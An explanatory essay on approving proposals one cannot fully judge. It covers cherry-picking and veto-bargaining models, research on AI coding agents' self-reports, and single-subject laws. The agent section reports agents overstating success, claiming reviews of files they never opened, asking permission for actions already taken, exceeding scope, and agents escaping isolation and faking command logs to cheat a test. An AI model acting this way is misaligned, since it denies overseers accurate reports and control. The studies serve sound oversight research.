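An approver who can't judge a proposal on its merits can still ask why the proposer chose it. If he had many alternatives, he may have picked the one that suits him best and leaves her worse off. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) shows that this suspicion can lead a rational approver to refuse most proposals, even when most of them would benefit both sides.

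One example is the US Senate's rejection of the Treaty of Versailles in 1919. President Wilson had negotiated the treaty without consulting the Senate, and one article committed members of the League of Nations to come to each other's aid. Critics suspected that the article's real purpose was to shift power from Congress to the president, and they grew more suspicious when Wilson refused to rewrite it.

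### The hidden basket

In the model, chance determines the set of viable policies, which Ali and colleagues call the *basket*. The proposer sees the whole basket, knows what each policy is worth to both sides, and proposes one. With some probability the approver is *informed*, meaning she learns what the proposed policy is worth. Otherwise she knows only that he has proposed something. She never sees the rest of the basket, and he doesn't know whether she is informed. If she refuses, both sides get the default, worth 0 to each.

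In the main example, a policy *x* is worth *x* to the proposer and 2 − *x* to the approver. Both benefit if *x* is below 2, and only the proposer benefits if it is above 2. Each *x* is drawn independently from an exponential distribution with mean 1, so small values are common and large ones rare. About 86 percent of policies benefit both sides. The average policy is worth 1 to each, so if someone picked a policy at random, the approver should accept it unseen.

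Suppose first that she is never informed. Nothing then restrains the proposer, so he proposes the policy with the highest *x*. Among *K* draws, the lowest averages 1/*K*, the gap from there to the second lowest averages 1/(*K* − 1), and so on up to the last gap, which averages 1. The highest draw therefore averages

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*K*.

| Policies in the basket | Average *x* of his favorite | Approver's expected gain from accepting |
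|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 2.08 | −0.08 |
| 8 | 2.72 | −0.72 |

The approver accepts if the basket contains up to three policies and refuses everything if it contains more. Yet each additional policy makes the basket more likely to contain something good for both her and the proposer. If she were always informed, a larger basket would only help, because the proposer would offer his favorite among the policies that benefit her and she would accept it.

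### Why the approver must be unpredictable

Suppose the basket contains eight policies and the approver is informed a quarter of the time. Call the proposer's favorite policy *C* and his favorite among those that benefit the approver *M*. If *C* harms her, he has to choose between them. An informed approver would accept *M* but not *C*, while an uninformed one can't tell them apart.

If an uninformed approver always said yes, *C* would pass three quarters of the time and *M* every time. The proposer would then propose *C* whenever it was worth more than 4/3 as much to him as *M*. This would happen so often that she would lose on average by saying yes. If she always said no when uninformed, *C* would never pass, so he would propose *M*. But then she would gain 0.53 on average by saying yes.

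Neither policy can therefore last. In the only equilibrium, an uninformed approver accepts with some probability *α* that keeps his proposals just good enough to leave her indifferent. She doesn't have to toss a coin, as long as he can't predict her answer. *M* now passes with probability 0.25 + 0.75*α* and *C* with probability 0.75*α*, so he proposes *C* only if

*C*/*M* > 1 + 1/(3*α*).

The less often she accepts, the more tempting *C* has to be for him to propose it. In equilibrium *α* is about 0.17, so he proposes a harmful policy only when it is worth about three times as much to him as *M*. His proposal is therefore beneficial in about 84 percent of baskets. But she approves only about 38 percent of beneficial proposals and 13 percent of harmful ones, for an overall approval rate of 34 percent. In about half of all baskets, he proposes something good for both sides and she refuses it.

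Ali and colleagues compare the resulting payoffs with two alternatives:

| How the proposal is chosen | Proposer | Approver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| He chooses freely (equilibrium) | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| He commits to proposing only beneficial policies | 1.47 | 0.53 | 2.00 |
| Someone draws a policy from the basket at random | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.93 |

Every policy in the example is worth 2 in total, so the last column also shows how often something passes. If the proposer gave up all control over the choice, he would get 55 percent more and the approver would get about ten times as much. He would do best by committing to propose harmful policies just rarely enough that she still accepts everything when uninformed, much as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor designs an investigation.

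Larger baskets make the problem worse. As the number of policies grows, the share of proposals that are beneficial approaches 100 percent, while the approval rate falls toward 25 percent, the share of cases in which the approver is informed. With many policies to choose from, *M* is usually just below 2 and gives her almost nothing. She may lose a great deal from a harmful proposal, so even a small risk of one justifies refusing.

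The approval rate falls this far because the exponential distribution puts no limit on how much a harmful policy can be worth to the proposer. If the limit were three times the value of the best policy that benefits both sides, an uninformed approver would accept about one proposal in six, even from a very large basket.

### Why a proposer may want more scrutiny

In this model, the proposer wants the approver to know more, up to a point. In the example, both their payoffs rise in proportion to the chance that she is informed until that chance reaches about two thirds, by which time they have more than doubled.

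When the approver's chance of being informed is below two thirds, the proposer makes the same proposals whatever that chance is. But as she becomes more likely to be informed, and so to catch a harmful proposal, she can say yes more often when uninformed without tempting him to make more of them. Above two thirds, she always says yes when uninformed, so more scrutiny only stops more of his harmful proposals, which hurts him and helps her. Even so, he would get 1.47 if she were always informed, far more than the 0.58 he gets when she is informed a quarter of the time.

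An honest proposer has even more reason to want checks. Suppose one proposer would never propose a harmful policy, but the approver can't tell him apart from the others. His proposals also pass only 38 percent of the time, so his payoff is about 0.55. If she could check them, it would be 1.47.

The power to bundle can hurt a proposer for the same reason, because it gives him more versions to choose from. With three optional clauses, a bill has eight possible versions. The limit of three policies doesn't carry over directly, because the model assumes independent draws and versions of one bill have much in common. But a legislator who has no time to read a long bill, and knows that its authors could have added almost anything, has some reason to vote against it even if they added nothing. Authors who want to pass a clean bill may therefore benefit from a rule against riders and from review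 by people the legislator trusts. Reynolds and Hanson's interviewees described such a review, in which senior members of both parties had to agree to each addition to a spending bill.

Scrutiny also affects how hard the proposer works. When finding viable policies takes effort, he works hardest if the approver is informed just often enough that she always says yes when uninformed. Being better at finding policies can hurt him, because she knows he can wait for one that suits him better. In one version of the model, where viable policies turn up at random as he searches, doubling the rate from three to six per unit of time lowers his payoff by 44 percent and hers by 35 percent.

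### When he must offer a choice

Some rules require the proposer to offer several options. In many countries, for example, the body that nominates judges must put forward several candidates. Such a rule can help an approver even if she can't evaluate any of the options, because it makes it harder for the proposer to offer only his favorite.

Suppose she is never informed and he must offer two policies. He offers his two favorites, and she can only pick one blindly or refuse both. The average *x* she faces is 1/2 lower than with a single proposal, so she accepts when the basket holds up to six policies, rather than up to three.

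Requiring a proposer to offer a menu of options can reduce trust if the menu is too narrow. With eight policies and a quarter chance that the approver is informed, requiring two options instead of one lowers the approval rate from about a third to about a quarter. A proposer who offers one policy has to choose between satisfying an informed approver and exploiting an uninformed one, but with two he can include one policy that an informed approver will accept and another that mainly benefits him. An uninformed approver expects this and always refuses.

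In large baskets, the menu must contain more than 1/*e*, or about 37 percent, of the viable policies before the approver will choose blindly. This is because the highest fraction *b* of the draws averages 1 + ln(1/*b*), which equals her limit of 2 when *b* is 1/*e*. Even a narrow menu can leave her better off, because when informed she can usually find something acceptable on it. In the example, she does better with two options at every basket size from two to ten, while the proposer does better only when there are four to seven policies.

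### Announcing in advance what qualifies

The approver in the example could announce that she will refuse anything she can't evaluate. If the proposer believed her, he would always propose a beneficial policy when he had one, and her payoff would rise from 0.10 to about 0.13. But she would then do better to accept his proposals unseen, so he has little reason to believe her. The rule would also reduce his payoff from 0.58 to about 0.37.

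Armstrong and Vickers (2010), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, study an approver who commits in advance to which projects she will accept. A proposer then picks his favorite among the available projects that qualify. She can evaluate the project he proposes but doesn't know which others were available. Her best rule excludes some projects that she can see would benefit her.

A 2008 version of the paper, in which Armstrong and Vickers discuss mergers, shows why an approver might refuse good proposals. Suppose a regulator cares about the total gain to firms and consumers. One possible merger would raise profits by 10 and cost consumers 4, for a total gain of 6. Another would give 5 to each, for a total of 10. If the regulator approves every merger with a positive total, a firm that could make either will propose the first. If the regulator blocks all mergers that hurt consumers, the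 firm will propose the second, and the total gain will be 4 higher. But if only the first merger is possible, the stricter rule blocks it and the gain of 6 is lost. The stricter rule therefore does better on average if more than 60 percent of the firms that could make the first merger could also make the second.

If the approver excludes projects that barely benefit her, she loses almost nothing when the proposer has no alternative and may gain a lot when he has one. She should be strictest about the projects he likes most, because if she excludes one of those, he is more likely to have another acceptable project to fall back on.

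In one worked case, a project is worth *u* to him and *v* to her. All values of *u* from 0 to 1 and of *v* from −1 to 1 are equally likely, and he has *μ* projects on average (the number follows a Poisson distribution). If she cares only about *v*, her best rule is to accept a project when

*v* ≥ *μu* / (4 + *μu*).

If he has four projects on average, a project worth 1 to him must be worth at least 0.5 to her. If he has twelve on average, the same project must be worth at least 0.75 to her. A project worth almost nothing to him qualifies as long as it doesn't harm her.

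The rule works only if she keeps to it. When he reports that nothing qualifies, she will be tempted to relax it, and if he expects her to give in, he has no reason to offer the project she prefers. In a version where he must search for projects at his own expense, her best rule may allow some projects that harm her, because otherwise he would search less.

An announced standard can protect the approver fairly well. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025) reports that Kleinberg and Kleinberg proved in 2018 that a simple threshold can guarantee her at least half of what she would get if she saw every option and chose for herself. The figure rises to about 63 percent if all the options are independent draws from the same distribution. No comparable guarantee exists if she can't verify the value of what the proposer offers. Under some conditions, she can get almost the full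 amount if enough similar proposers compete.

A proposer could also reveal several options and let the approver choose. *Screening for Choice Sets* (Gan and Li, 2026) assumes that he can hide options but not invent them, and that a more capable proposer has all the options of a less capable one, plus others. The approver's best rule may then include ranges in which the proposer gets no reward for revealing more.

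### Refusing in the hope of a better offer

An approver may also refuse a good proposal because she expects a better one. President Obama once vetoed a bill but promised to sign it if Congress addressed his concerns. In *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, Ali and colleagues study a proposer who can keep making offers until the approver accepts one. Here the approver has the hidden information, because she understands every offer but the proposer doesn't know her ideal outcome.

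Suppose the default is 0 and the proposer's ideal is 1. There is a 30 percent chance that the approver's ideal is 0.4 and a 70 percent chance that it is 0.75. Each side dislikes a policy in proportion to its distance from their ideal. An approver with the lower ideal accepts nothing above 0.8, while one with the higher ideal would accept 1 if it were the only alternative to the default. If the proposer could make only one offer, he would do best to offer 0.8, which either type of approver would accept.

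A proposer who offers 1 first and comes down to 0.8 if refused would end up with little more than 0.8 if the approver is patient. With an ideal of 0.75, she much prefers 0.8 to 1, so she will refuse the first offer and wait for the second.

The proposer can do better by first offering just below 0.5, then insisting on 1 if the approver refuses. An approver with the lower ideal accepts the first offer, but one with the higher ideal is willing to refuse it because 1 is about as close to her ideal as 0.5 is. The average policy is about 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.85. Ali and colleagues call this *leapfrogging*. Under certain conditions, a patient proposer can use it to get almost as much as if he could commit to all his offers in advance.

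Under somewhat different conditions, there is also an equilibrium in which the proposer makes one concession after another and the approver gets almost exactly what she wants, unless her ideal is extreme. Which equilibrium occurs depends on what each side expects of the other. In some settings, a proposer who faces unfavorable expectations would do better with a single final offer than with a chance to try again after a refusal.

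### Where real approvals differ

The uninformed approver in the cherry-picking model gets no description of the proposal. Real proposals almost always come with one, but a mere assurance that a proposal is good wouldn't help her, because a proposer with a harmful policy would say the same. A description helps if she can check it. For instance, a verified list of an email's recipients would show whether it goes to the wrong person. And if the proposer could prove his proposal's value, his silence would count against him, as in the unraveling argument. The trap is therefore most relevant to proposals whose effects are hard to verify, such as a treaty or a long bill.

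The model also has only one round, so the proposer has no reputation to protect. If he expects to come back often, he may give up a harmful proposal today to keep her trust. In the example he has a strong reason to, since a reputation for making only beneficial proposals would raise his payoff from 0.58 to 1.47 each time. But he can build that reputation only if the approver later finds out what she approved, which may never happen.

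Real approvers can also often choose to look more closely, whereas in the model chance determines whether the approver is informed. Looking more closely may not remove all harmful proposals. In models of auditing, an inspector who can't commit to a schedule usually inspects at random, and some cheating has to remain because inspecting wouldn't be worth the effort otherwise.

The least realistic assumption in Ali and colleagues' model may be that the approver draws the right conclusion from how the proposer selects proposals. They prove results and give historical illustrations, but they don't test how people behave. Approvers as trusting as many of the participants in Jin, Luca and Martin's disclosure experiments will refuse fewer good proposals than the model predicts. They will also receive more harmful ones, because their willingness to refuse is what restrains the proposer.

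## How accurately AI agents describe their own actions

An AI agent usually writes its own description of what it proposes to do or has done. Researchers can measure how accurate these descriptions are because other software records what the agent did.

### Plan, log and report

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares three records of the work of coding agents, which write and edit software for their users. The *stated plan* is what the agent says it will do, such as read a settings file, change some code and run the tests. The surrounding software, not the agent, writes the *action log*, which lists the commands the agent ran and the files it opened or changed. The *report* is the agent's final message to the user about what it did and how the work turned out.

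The approver usually sees the agent's report. The log is often available too, but it is much longer, and developers tend to rely on summaries and spot checks.

An agent's description can reach the approver before or after the action. A *confirmation request*, like the request to send the report to Dana, comes before it. A final report comes afterwards, when the user decides whether to accept the work. She can still throw away bad code then, but she can't recall an email. A *pull request*, which proposes adding finished code to a project, falls in between because the agent has already written the code, but it has no effect on the project until a maintainer approves it.

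Most of the evidence concerns final reports and pull requests, because researchers can compare them with a log or a code change. It doesn't establish how accurate confirmation requests are or whether people read them. A confirmation request usually covers a single action, so it has less to leave out than a report on an hour's work. But the agent may then do something other than what it described. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) reports that some agents ask permission for actions they have already taken, as if those actions were still pending.

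### Mismatched pull requests

In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests that five coding agents had submitted to popular public projects. They automatically scored each description on whether its length suited the amount of code changed, whether the agent had changed the kinds of files the description mentioned, and whether the wording fitted the type of task. For example, a description that promised new tests would lose points if the agent had changed no test files. By this score, 406 descriptions, or 1.7 percent, were seriously mismatched with the code.

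The score is rough. Gong and colleagues compared it with their own judgments of 600 pull requests and found that about a quarter of the descriptions it flagged were not seriously mismatched, and that it missed about 45 percent of the seriously mismatched ones. A description could also mention all the right kinds of files and still leave out a change the maintainer would refuse.

In 45 percent of the 432 descriptions judged partly or wholly inaccurate, the agent claimed changes it had not made. Another 22 percent left out significant changes, which is the error closest to selective description, and 19 percent contained placeholder text.

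Maintainers accepted 28.3 percent of the pull requests whose descriptions seriously mismatched the code and 80.0 percent of the others. These figures don't show whether inaccurate descriptions help or hurt a pull request's chances. To find out, someone would have to submit the same code with accurate descriptions and compare the acceptance rates. If maintainers would have accepted only 10 percent of the mismatched pull requests with accurate descriptions, the inaccurate descriptions nearly tripled the acceptance rate.

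Many of the mismatched pull requests were probably unfinished work. GitHub Copilot submitted 234 of the 406, and maintainers accepted 3.4 percent of those. Most of Copilot's inaccurate descriptions described changes it had not made. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that a pull request contains any changes, and to watch for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". A maintainer who rejects an empty pull request does so because there is nothing to accept, not because the description is bad.

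For the other four agents together, the acceptance rates work out at 62.2 percent for mismatched pull requests and 82.5 percent for the rest. Leaving out Copilot shrinks the gap from 52 points to 20. Some gap remains after adjusting statistically for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, but the adjustment doesn't cover code quality, and an agent that has lost track of a task may write both bad code and a bad description.

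Maintainers may be much more forgiving of omissions than of other inaccuracies. Leaving out changes was the most common fault in Cursor's inaccurate descriptions, and maintainers accepted 67.7 percent of its pull requests with such descriptions, compared with 73.3 percent of its others. But only 31 of its pull requests had inaccurate descriptions, too few to tell whether the omissions affected acceptance.

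### What reports leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used SWE-chat, a public collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. In 5,115 sessions, they could compare the agent's final report with the log. They matched each claim in a report to at most one action and found that the average report referred to 9.4 percent of the agent's actions.

The figure was almost certain to be low, because the typical session had 59 actions and the typical report contained four claims. At one action per claim, such a report could cover at most 7 percent of the log. An agent's statement that it had updated twelve files would count as a reference to one action, although any reader would understand that there were more. Many actions are also searches or file reads that the user has no reason to hear about.

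Omission alone is not deception, since the missing facts may not matter to the approver. About 0.3 percent of the actions in the collection were commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and its contents. Leaving out one of those could matter more than leaving out fifty file reads, but each omission counts equally toward the omission rate.

Agents' reports left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the log in sessions where the developer later changed or removed some of the agent's code. If agents were using omissions to hide trouble, the difference should be much larger. This is a weak test, because developers change code for many reasons, but the result fits ordinary brevity better than concealment.

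Agents abandoned an average of 28 percent of their planned steps. When an agent followed its plan exactly, the sequence of actions in its report tended to match the log more closely than the plan. The further it departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log (correlation 0.55). Suppose an agent plans to change some code, run the tests and publish the result, but skips the tests. A report that resembled the plan would imply that the agent had run them, and a user who had approved the plan would see nothing unusual.

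The measure behind this result is coarse: it sorts everything into six broad types of action, and most reports contain only a few claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also stress that the measure does not establish intent or show that reports are wrong about outcomes. An agent might rely on its plan when writing a summary simply because the plan is a convenient outline.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to count unsupported claims by having a language model compare each claim with the log. A human coder then checked 99 of the model's verdicts. The model had accepted 66 of these claims, while the coder accepted only 36, and the two agreed so poorly that the researchers drew no conclusions from the count. The coder rejected "All tests pass", for example, because the agent had searched the test files in that session but never run them. An approver who asks one AI model to check another's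 report may therefore be reassured about claims that the log doesn't support.

### Unsupported claims and a detector

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, had people compare the claims in 435 reports from randomly chosen SWE-chat sessions with the earlier conversation and the record of the agent's commands. They called a claim *unfaithful* if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established. A missing test alone didn't make a claim unfaithful.

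They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.24 percent, and three or more in 57. This rate is far above the 1.7 percent for pull requests mainly because the standard is stricter. A report counted if it contained a single unfaithful claim, which could concern a test result, the cause of a bug or the state of a live website. Gong and colleagues' score would not detect any of these. Many such claims would not change an approver's decision, so 37 percent is not the share of reports that would mislead one about something important.

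Yang and colleagues separately analyzed 339 claims that users challenged and agents then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69 percent, the agent had overstated its success. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about had not changed. Another reported that the live version of a program was "deployed and healthy" after a fix, but the health check had examined an older version without the fix.

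In both cases the agent had done real work, and a user who looked for signs of it would have found them. This makes overstatement harder to catch than outright invention. Once a user challenged a claim, resolving it took an average of 4.3 further user turns and nearly 13 minutes of recorded agent time.

The 69 percent figure probably exaggerates how often unfaithful claims are overstatements. Users notice when a claimed fix doesn't work, but they have little reason to challenge an agent that understates what it did.

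Yang and colleagues used these patterns to build *FaithDetector*, which runs on OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. It picks out the checkable claims in a report, compares each with the records from before the report and explains its verdict. The researchers instructed it to look for the kinds of mistakes found in the challenged claims. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

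They tested both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports. The published percentages imply that 484 of these claims, about one in five, were unfaithful:

| | Simple question | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 289 | 421 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 195 | 63 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | 78 | 42 |

This is much better than the failed check in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study, which used an older and smaller model. Automated checking of agents' claims seems feasible, at least when the checker is a strong model with access to full records. The test may overstate the detector's accuracy, though, because the same team wrote its instructions and decided which claims were unfaithful. Some of its false alarms are also debatable. For example, it rejected a claim that installing software had created a file, because the agent had not looked for the file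 afterwards. The researchers accepted the claim because the installation normally creates that file.

FaithDetector checks the claims a report contains, so it offers little protection against selective description. A report with one true sentence and a serious omission could pass. Yang and colleagues warn that agents rewarded only for avoiding false claims would learn to say less, and that training them against an imperfect detector may teach them to evade it. They suggest testing any scoring method on an overstated report, an accurate one and one so cautious that it hides real progress, all describing the same work. The accurate report should score highest.

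### Reviews of files the agent never opened

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied an important omission, agents' failure to disclose that they had skipped files in a review. They asked agents to review a set of files, for instance to find security problems in a billing service or errors in a collection of mathematical proofs. They also asked the agents to explain how they had scoped the review, so an agent that skipped some files had an opportunity to say so.

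The test covered twelve models and five tasks, with 20 runs of each task per model. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three tasks, which left 1,140 runs. The files were never too long for the model to handle. The standard for counting a file as opened was lenient, since it was enough for the agent's search results to include one line found only in that file.

Even so, agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs, or 68 percent. They described these incomplete reviews as follows:

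| What the agent reported | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|
| It had reviewed everything | 409 | 52.8% |
| Nothing that revealed the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Some files remained unread | 152 | 19.6% |

About four in five incomplete reviews were misleading, because of either a false claim or an omission. The balance between the two varied by model. When Claude Fable 5 left files unopened, it claimed a complete review in 39 of 53 cases and failed to mention the unopened files in one. Grok-4.6 failed to mention them in 54 of 82 cases and made a false claim in eight. Checking only for false statements would make Grok-4.6 seem far more candid than it was.

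The researchers had planted defects in the files, so they could measure what a reader might miss by relying on a misleading report. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of the defects they could have found, compared with 32 percent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77 percent, but their users at least knew that the review was incomplete.

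In a further experiment, Smyth and colleagues required some agents to hand parts of the review to *subagents*, additional agents that work under the main one. This led them to open more files, but when they still missed some, the share of misleading reports rose for the Claude models and stayed close to 100 percent for the GPT models.

These figures don't carry over to everyday use. The researchers designed demanding tasks partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behavior. Another AI model judged what each report had claimed, and developers have since released newer models. The study is still good evidence that agents can misdescribe feasible work when nobody has pressured them or told them to deceive.

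### What users notice

Users have also complained that agents misrepresent their actions. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 4,367 that described an agent handling a task in a way its user had not expected. They sorted these complaints into 23 kinds of failure in seven groups. The failures include exceeding the authority the user had granted, misrepresenting actions, and using up time and money without making progress.

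Reddit posts can't show how common each failure is, because people post about what annoys or surprises them and can report only what they notice. Mittal and colleagues therefore also presented concrete scenarios to 73 experienced users. These users thought the failures they rated most severe were also the hardest to notice. Those who had experienced a failure considered it easier to notice than did those who only thought it could happen.

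These are opinions about how noticeable the failures are, not test results. If they are right, complaints will underrepresent the most harmful failures. The same problem affects Yang and colleagues' collection of challenged claims, but not their random sample of reports.

### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Inaccurate reporting by a model contributed to one developer's decision to withhold it. In late September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that one concerned staying within the authorized scope of a task and the other reporting the actions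 it had taken. Kobie's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (2026) summarizes reports that the model also failed to tell users what it had or had not done.

OpenAI had released the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, earlier the same month and described it as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope. An agent's conduct can therefore get worse in a new version even after the developer improved it in the previous one.

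Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and avoiding what she called "laziness" when it meets an obstacle. A model trained to push through obstacles may do things the user never approved, which gives it more to disclose. That could explain why the two problems appeared together, although the announcement doesn't establish it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety document that accompanies the model, has a separate section on one form of deception.

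### Error, training or concealment

When an agent leaves a recipient out of a request, the reason matters for what would prevent the next omission. The agent may have made a mistake, its training may have rewarded reports that win approval, or it may have left the recipient out because it expected the user to object. These explanations predict different patterns:

| Explanation | Which inaccuracies to expect | What should reduce them |
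|---|---|---|
| Error | Some that flatter the agent and some that don't | A more capable agent or better notes |
| Training that rewards approval | Mostly exaggerated success | Training that rewards accurate reports |
| Concealment | Mostly about facts the approver would object to | An agent that expects to be caught |

Some inaccuracies are plainly errors. One agent in Yang and colleagues' study created four to-do files and reported that the total had risen from 6 to 14 instead of 10, a mistake that gained it nothing. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich similarly suggest that an agent may believe it has reached a result that its log doesn't support.

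Error alone is a poor explanation for agents' failure to disclose unread files, because the record of which files an agent had opened was part of the material it was working with. If lack of ability were to blame, more capable models should also have disclosed their gaps more often, but Smyth and colleagues found no such pattern within either the Claude or the GPT family. However, they did not count agents that had opened every file but reported a gap, so their data can't show whether agents also made the opposite mistake.

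A more general reason agents exaggerate their success is their training. Developers improve agents partly through *reinforcement learning*, which makes behavior more likely if a grader scores it highly. If the grader sees a convincing report but doesn't check the work, a false claim of success can score as highly as a true one. Making a false claim saves an agent little work on an easy task, but much more on a long and tedious one.

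This can happen even if the grader never rewarded a false claim. If an agent finished every task in training, its claims of completion were always true, so it never learned the difference between finishing a task and claiming to have finished it. The difference would appear only when the agent later faced a harder task. Smyth and colleagues consider both explanations plausible but tested neither.

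Some evidence connects rewards to false claims. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, made false statements about its own actions, which OpenAI attributed to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues describe another case, in which developers trained a model to predict what software tools would return. The model learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate.

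OpenAI responded to o3's false claims by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in about 94 percent of their incomplete file reviews. The training may still have helped, since without it the figure might have been higher or the agents might have lied more in other situations. A fair test would compare two models that differ only in whether their graders checked reports against the logs.

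An agent conceals something when it leaves it out of a report because the approver would object to it. An attempt to falsify the log is stronger evidence of concealment than a false summary, because an agent that has merely lost track of its work might write a false summary but would have no reason to forge the log.

In 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to run in isolation broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security test. According to an analysis by the evaluation group METR, cited by Smyth and colleagues, agents that expected a scorer to inspect their records tried out ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked commands. This is strong evidence of concealment, but the incident was extreme and does little to explain why an ordinary coding agent writes "All tests pass" without running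 the tests.

For ordinary reports, the most direct test of selective omission would keep the work the same and change only what the approver objects to. Suppose an agent is about to email a document to Dana and an outside company. In half the trials, the user has said that outsiders must not see the document, and in the other half, that it doesn't matter. If the agent omits the company equally often in both halves, it is probably just being brief. If it omits the company mainly when the user would object, brevity can't explain the omission. None of the four studies that compared descriptions with code or logs ran such a test.

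Even that test would not fully separate concealment from the effects of training. An agent rewarded for winning approval could learn to leave out whatever tends to prevent it, even without anything like a plan to deceive. On present evidence, the likeliest explanation for most inaccurate reports seems to be a mixture of error and training that rewards apparent success, which fits both the pointless miscounts and the many false claims of completion. Concealment would be hardest to find in the cases that matter most, because users can't challenge an action that an agent has successfully hidden from them.

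## Laws that require separate decisions

In 98 BC, the Roman consuls Quintus Caecilius Metellus Nepos and Titus Didius passed the *Lex Caecilia Didia*, which banned bills that joined unrelated measures and required sponsors to publish a bill about three weeks before the vote. Cicero later explained that the people should not have to accept something they didn't want, or give up something they did want, because both were in the same bill. The Senate enforced the ban by declaring laws void. In 91 BC, after turning against the tribune Livius Drusus, it annulled his laws partly on this ground.

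US law limits bundling in three ways. Single-subject rules restrict what a proposer may put into one bill, item vetoes let a governor refuse part of a bill, and a federal securities rule gives shareholders a separate vote on each matter.

### Single-subject rules

Briffault's *The Single-Subject Rule* counts 43 state constitutions that limit each act of the legislature to one subject. Many of these provisions date from the early and middle nineteenth century. Many states also apply such a limit to initiatives, the ballot measures that citizens propose by petition.

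The rule usually matters only if somebody sues. A court then decides what the bill's subject is and whether every provision belongs to it. If a provision does not belong, the court may void the whole bill or strike only part of it. North Dakota's supreme court voided an entire budget bill in 2023, and legislators had to return for a special session to pass its contents again.

Striking only part of a measure is less disruptive but can leave voters worse off than if they had rejected all of it. Hasen and Matsusaka (2010) warn in *Some Skepticism About the “Separable Preferences” Approach to the Single Subject Rule* that sponsors could add a popular item to win the vote and let a court remove it afterwards. The approver who values item A at +5 and item B at −3 accepts the package for a gain of 2. If a court then decides that B is the measure's main purpose and strikes A, she is left with −3.

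The easiest way around a single-subject rule is to name a subject broad enough to cover everything. Missouri's appeals court, for example, let one measure on reproductive health care cover both abortion and gender care for minors. In CSG Midwest's *In the Midwest, every state constitution has a single-subject rule* (2024), Briffault calls the rule "a good idea in principle" but very hard to apply, because courts have no real guidance on whether to read "subject" broadly or narrowly. A judge who dislikes a law can choose the narrow reading.

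Rulings on what counts as a separate subject can be unpredictable. Florida's supreme court ruled on two initiatives on the same day in March 2006. One would have moved the drawing of electoral districts from the legislature to a commission and required each district to elect a single member. The court struck it down because it considered state districts, federal districts and the single-member requirement to be separate subjects. It upheld the other initiative, which limited marriage to a man and a woman and also restricted civil unions, because both parts concerned marriage. A Georgia court struck down a very similar marriage measure for having two subjects, but a higher court later reversed the decision.

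### A test based on voters' preferences

In *A Theory of Direct Democracy and the Single Subject Rule* (2010), Cooter and Gilbert proposed defining a subject by voters' preferences. A court would ask whether voters' support for one part of an initiative depends on whether the other part becomes law. If it does not for most voters, their preferences are separable and the parts must go on the ballot separately. Otherwise, the court should treat the parts as one subject.

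Under this test, closing schools on Lincoln's birthday and building a library would be two subjects. A new bridge and the toll that pays for it would probably be one, since many voters would want the toll only if they got the bridge.

Judges would have to learn voters' preferences mainly from polls. Hasen and Matsusaka object that pollsters can influence the answers by how they word the questions, and that both sides in a lawsuit could present polls that suited them. Campaigns would also have a reason to advertise two issues as one. Few voters have settled views on a topic like redistricting, so judges might have to guess.

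Hasen and Matsusaka also doubt that separating the parts always helps voters. They give an example with three voters and two projects:

| | Project A | Project B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | +100 | −1 | +99 |
| Voter 2 | −1 | +100 | +99 |
| Voter 3 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Total | +98 | +98 | +196 |

All these preferences are separable, so the test would require two votes, and each project would lose 2–1. As a package, the projects would pass 2–1, and two voters would gain a great deal while the third would lose almost nothing.

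If each −1 were −60, the package would still pass 2–1. Voters 1 and 2 would each gain 40, but voter 3 would lose 120, so together they would lose 40. The test gives the same result in both cases because it doesn't measure how much each voter would gain or lose.

Cooter and Gilbert (2010), in *Reply to Hasen and Matsusaka*, concede that a package can be beneficial but argue that the average package in an initiative is harmful, because tens of thousands of voters can't bargain with one another and the sponsors who write initiatives don't represent them. The theory is plausible, but neither side offers data on how often packages help or harm voters.

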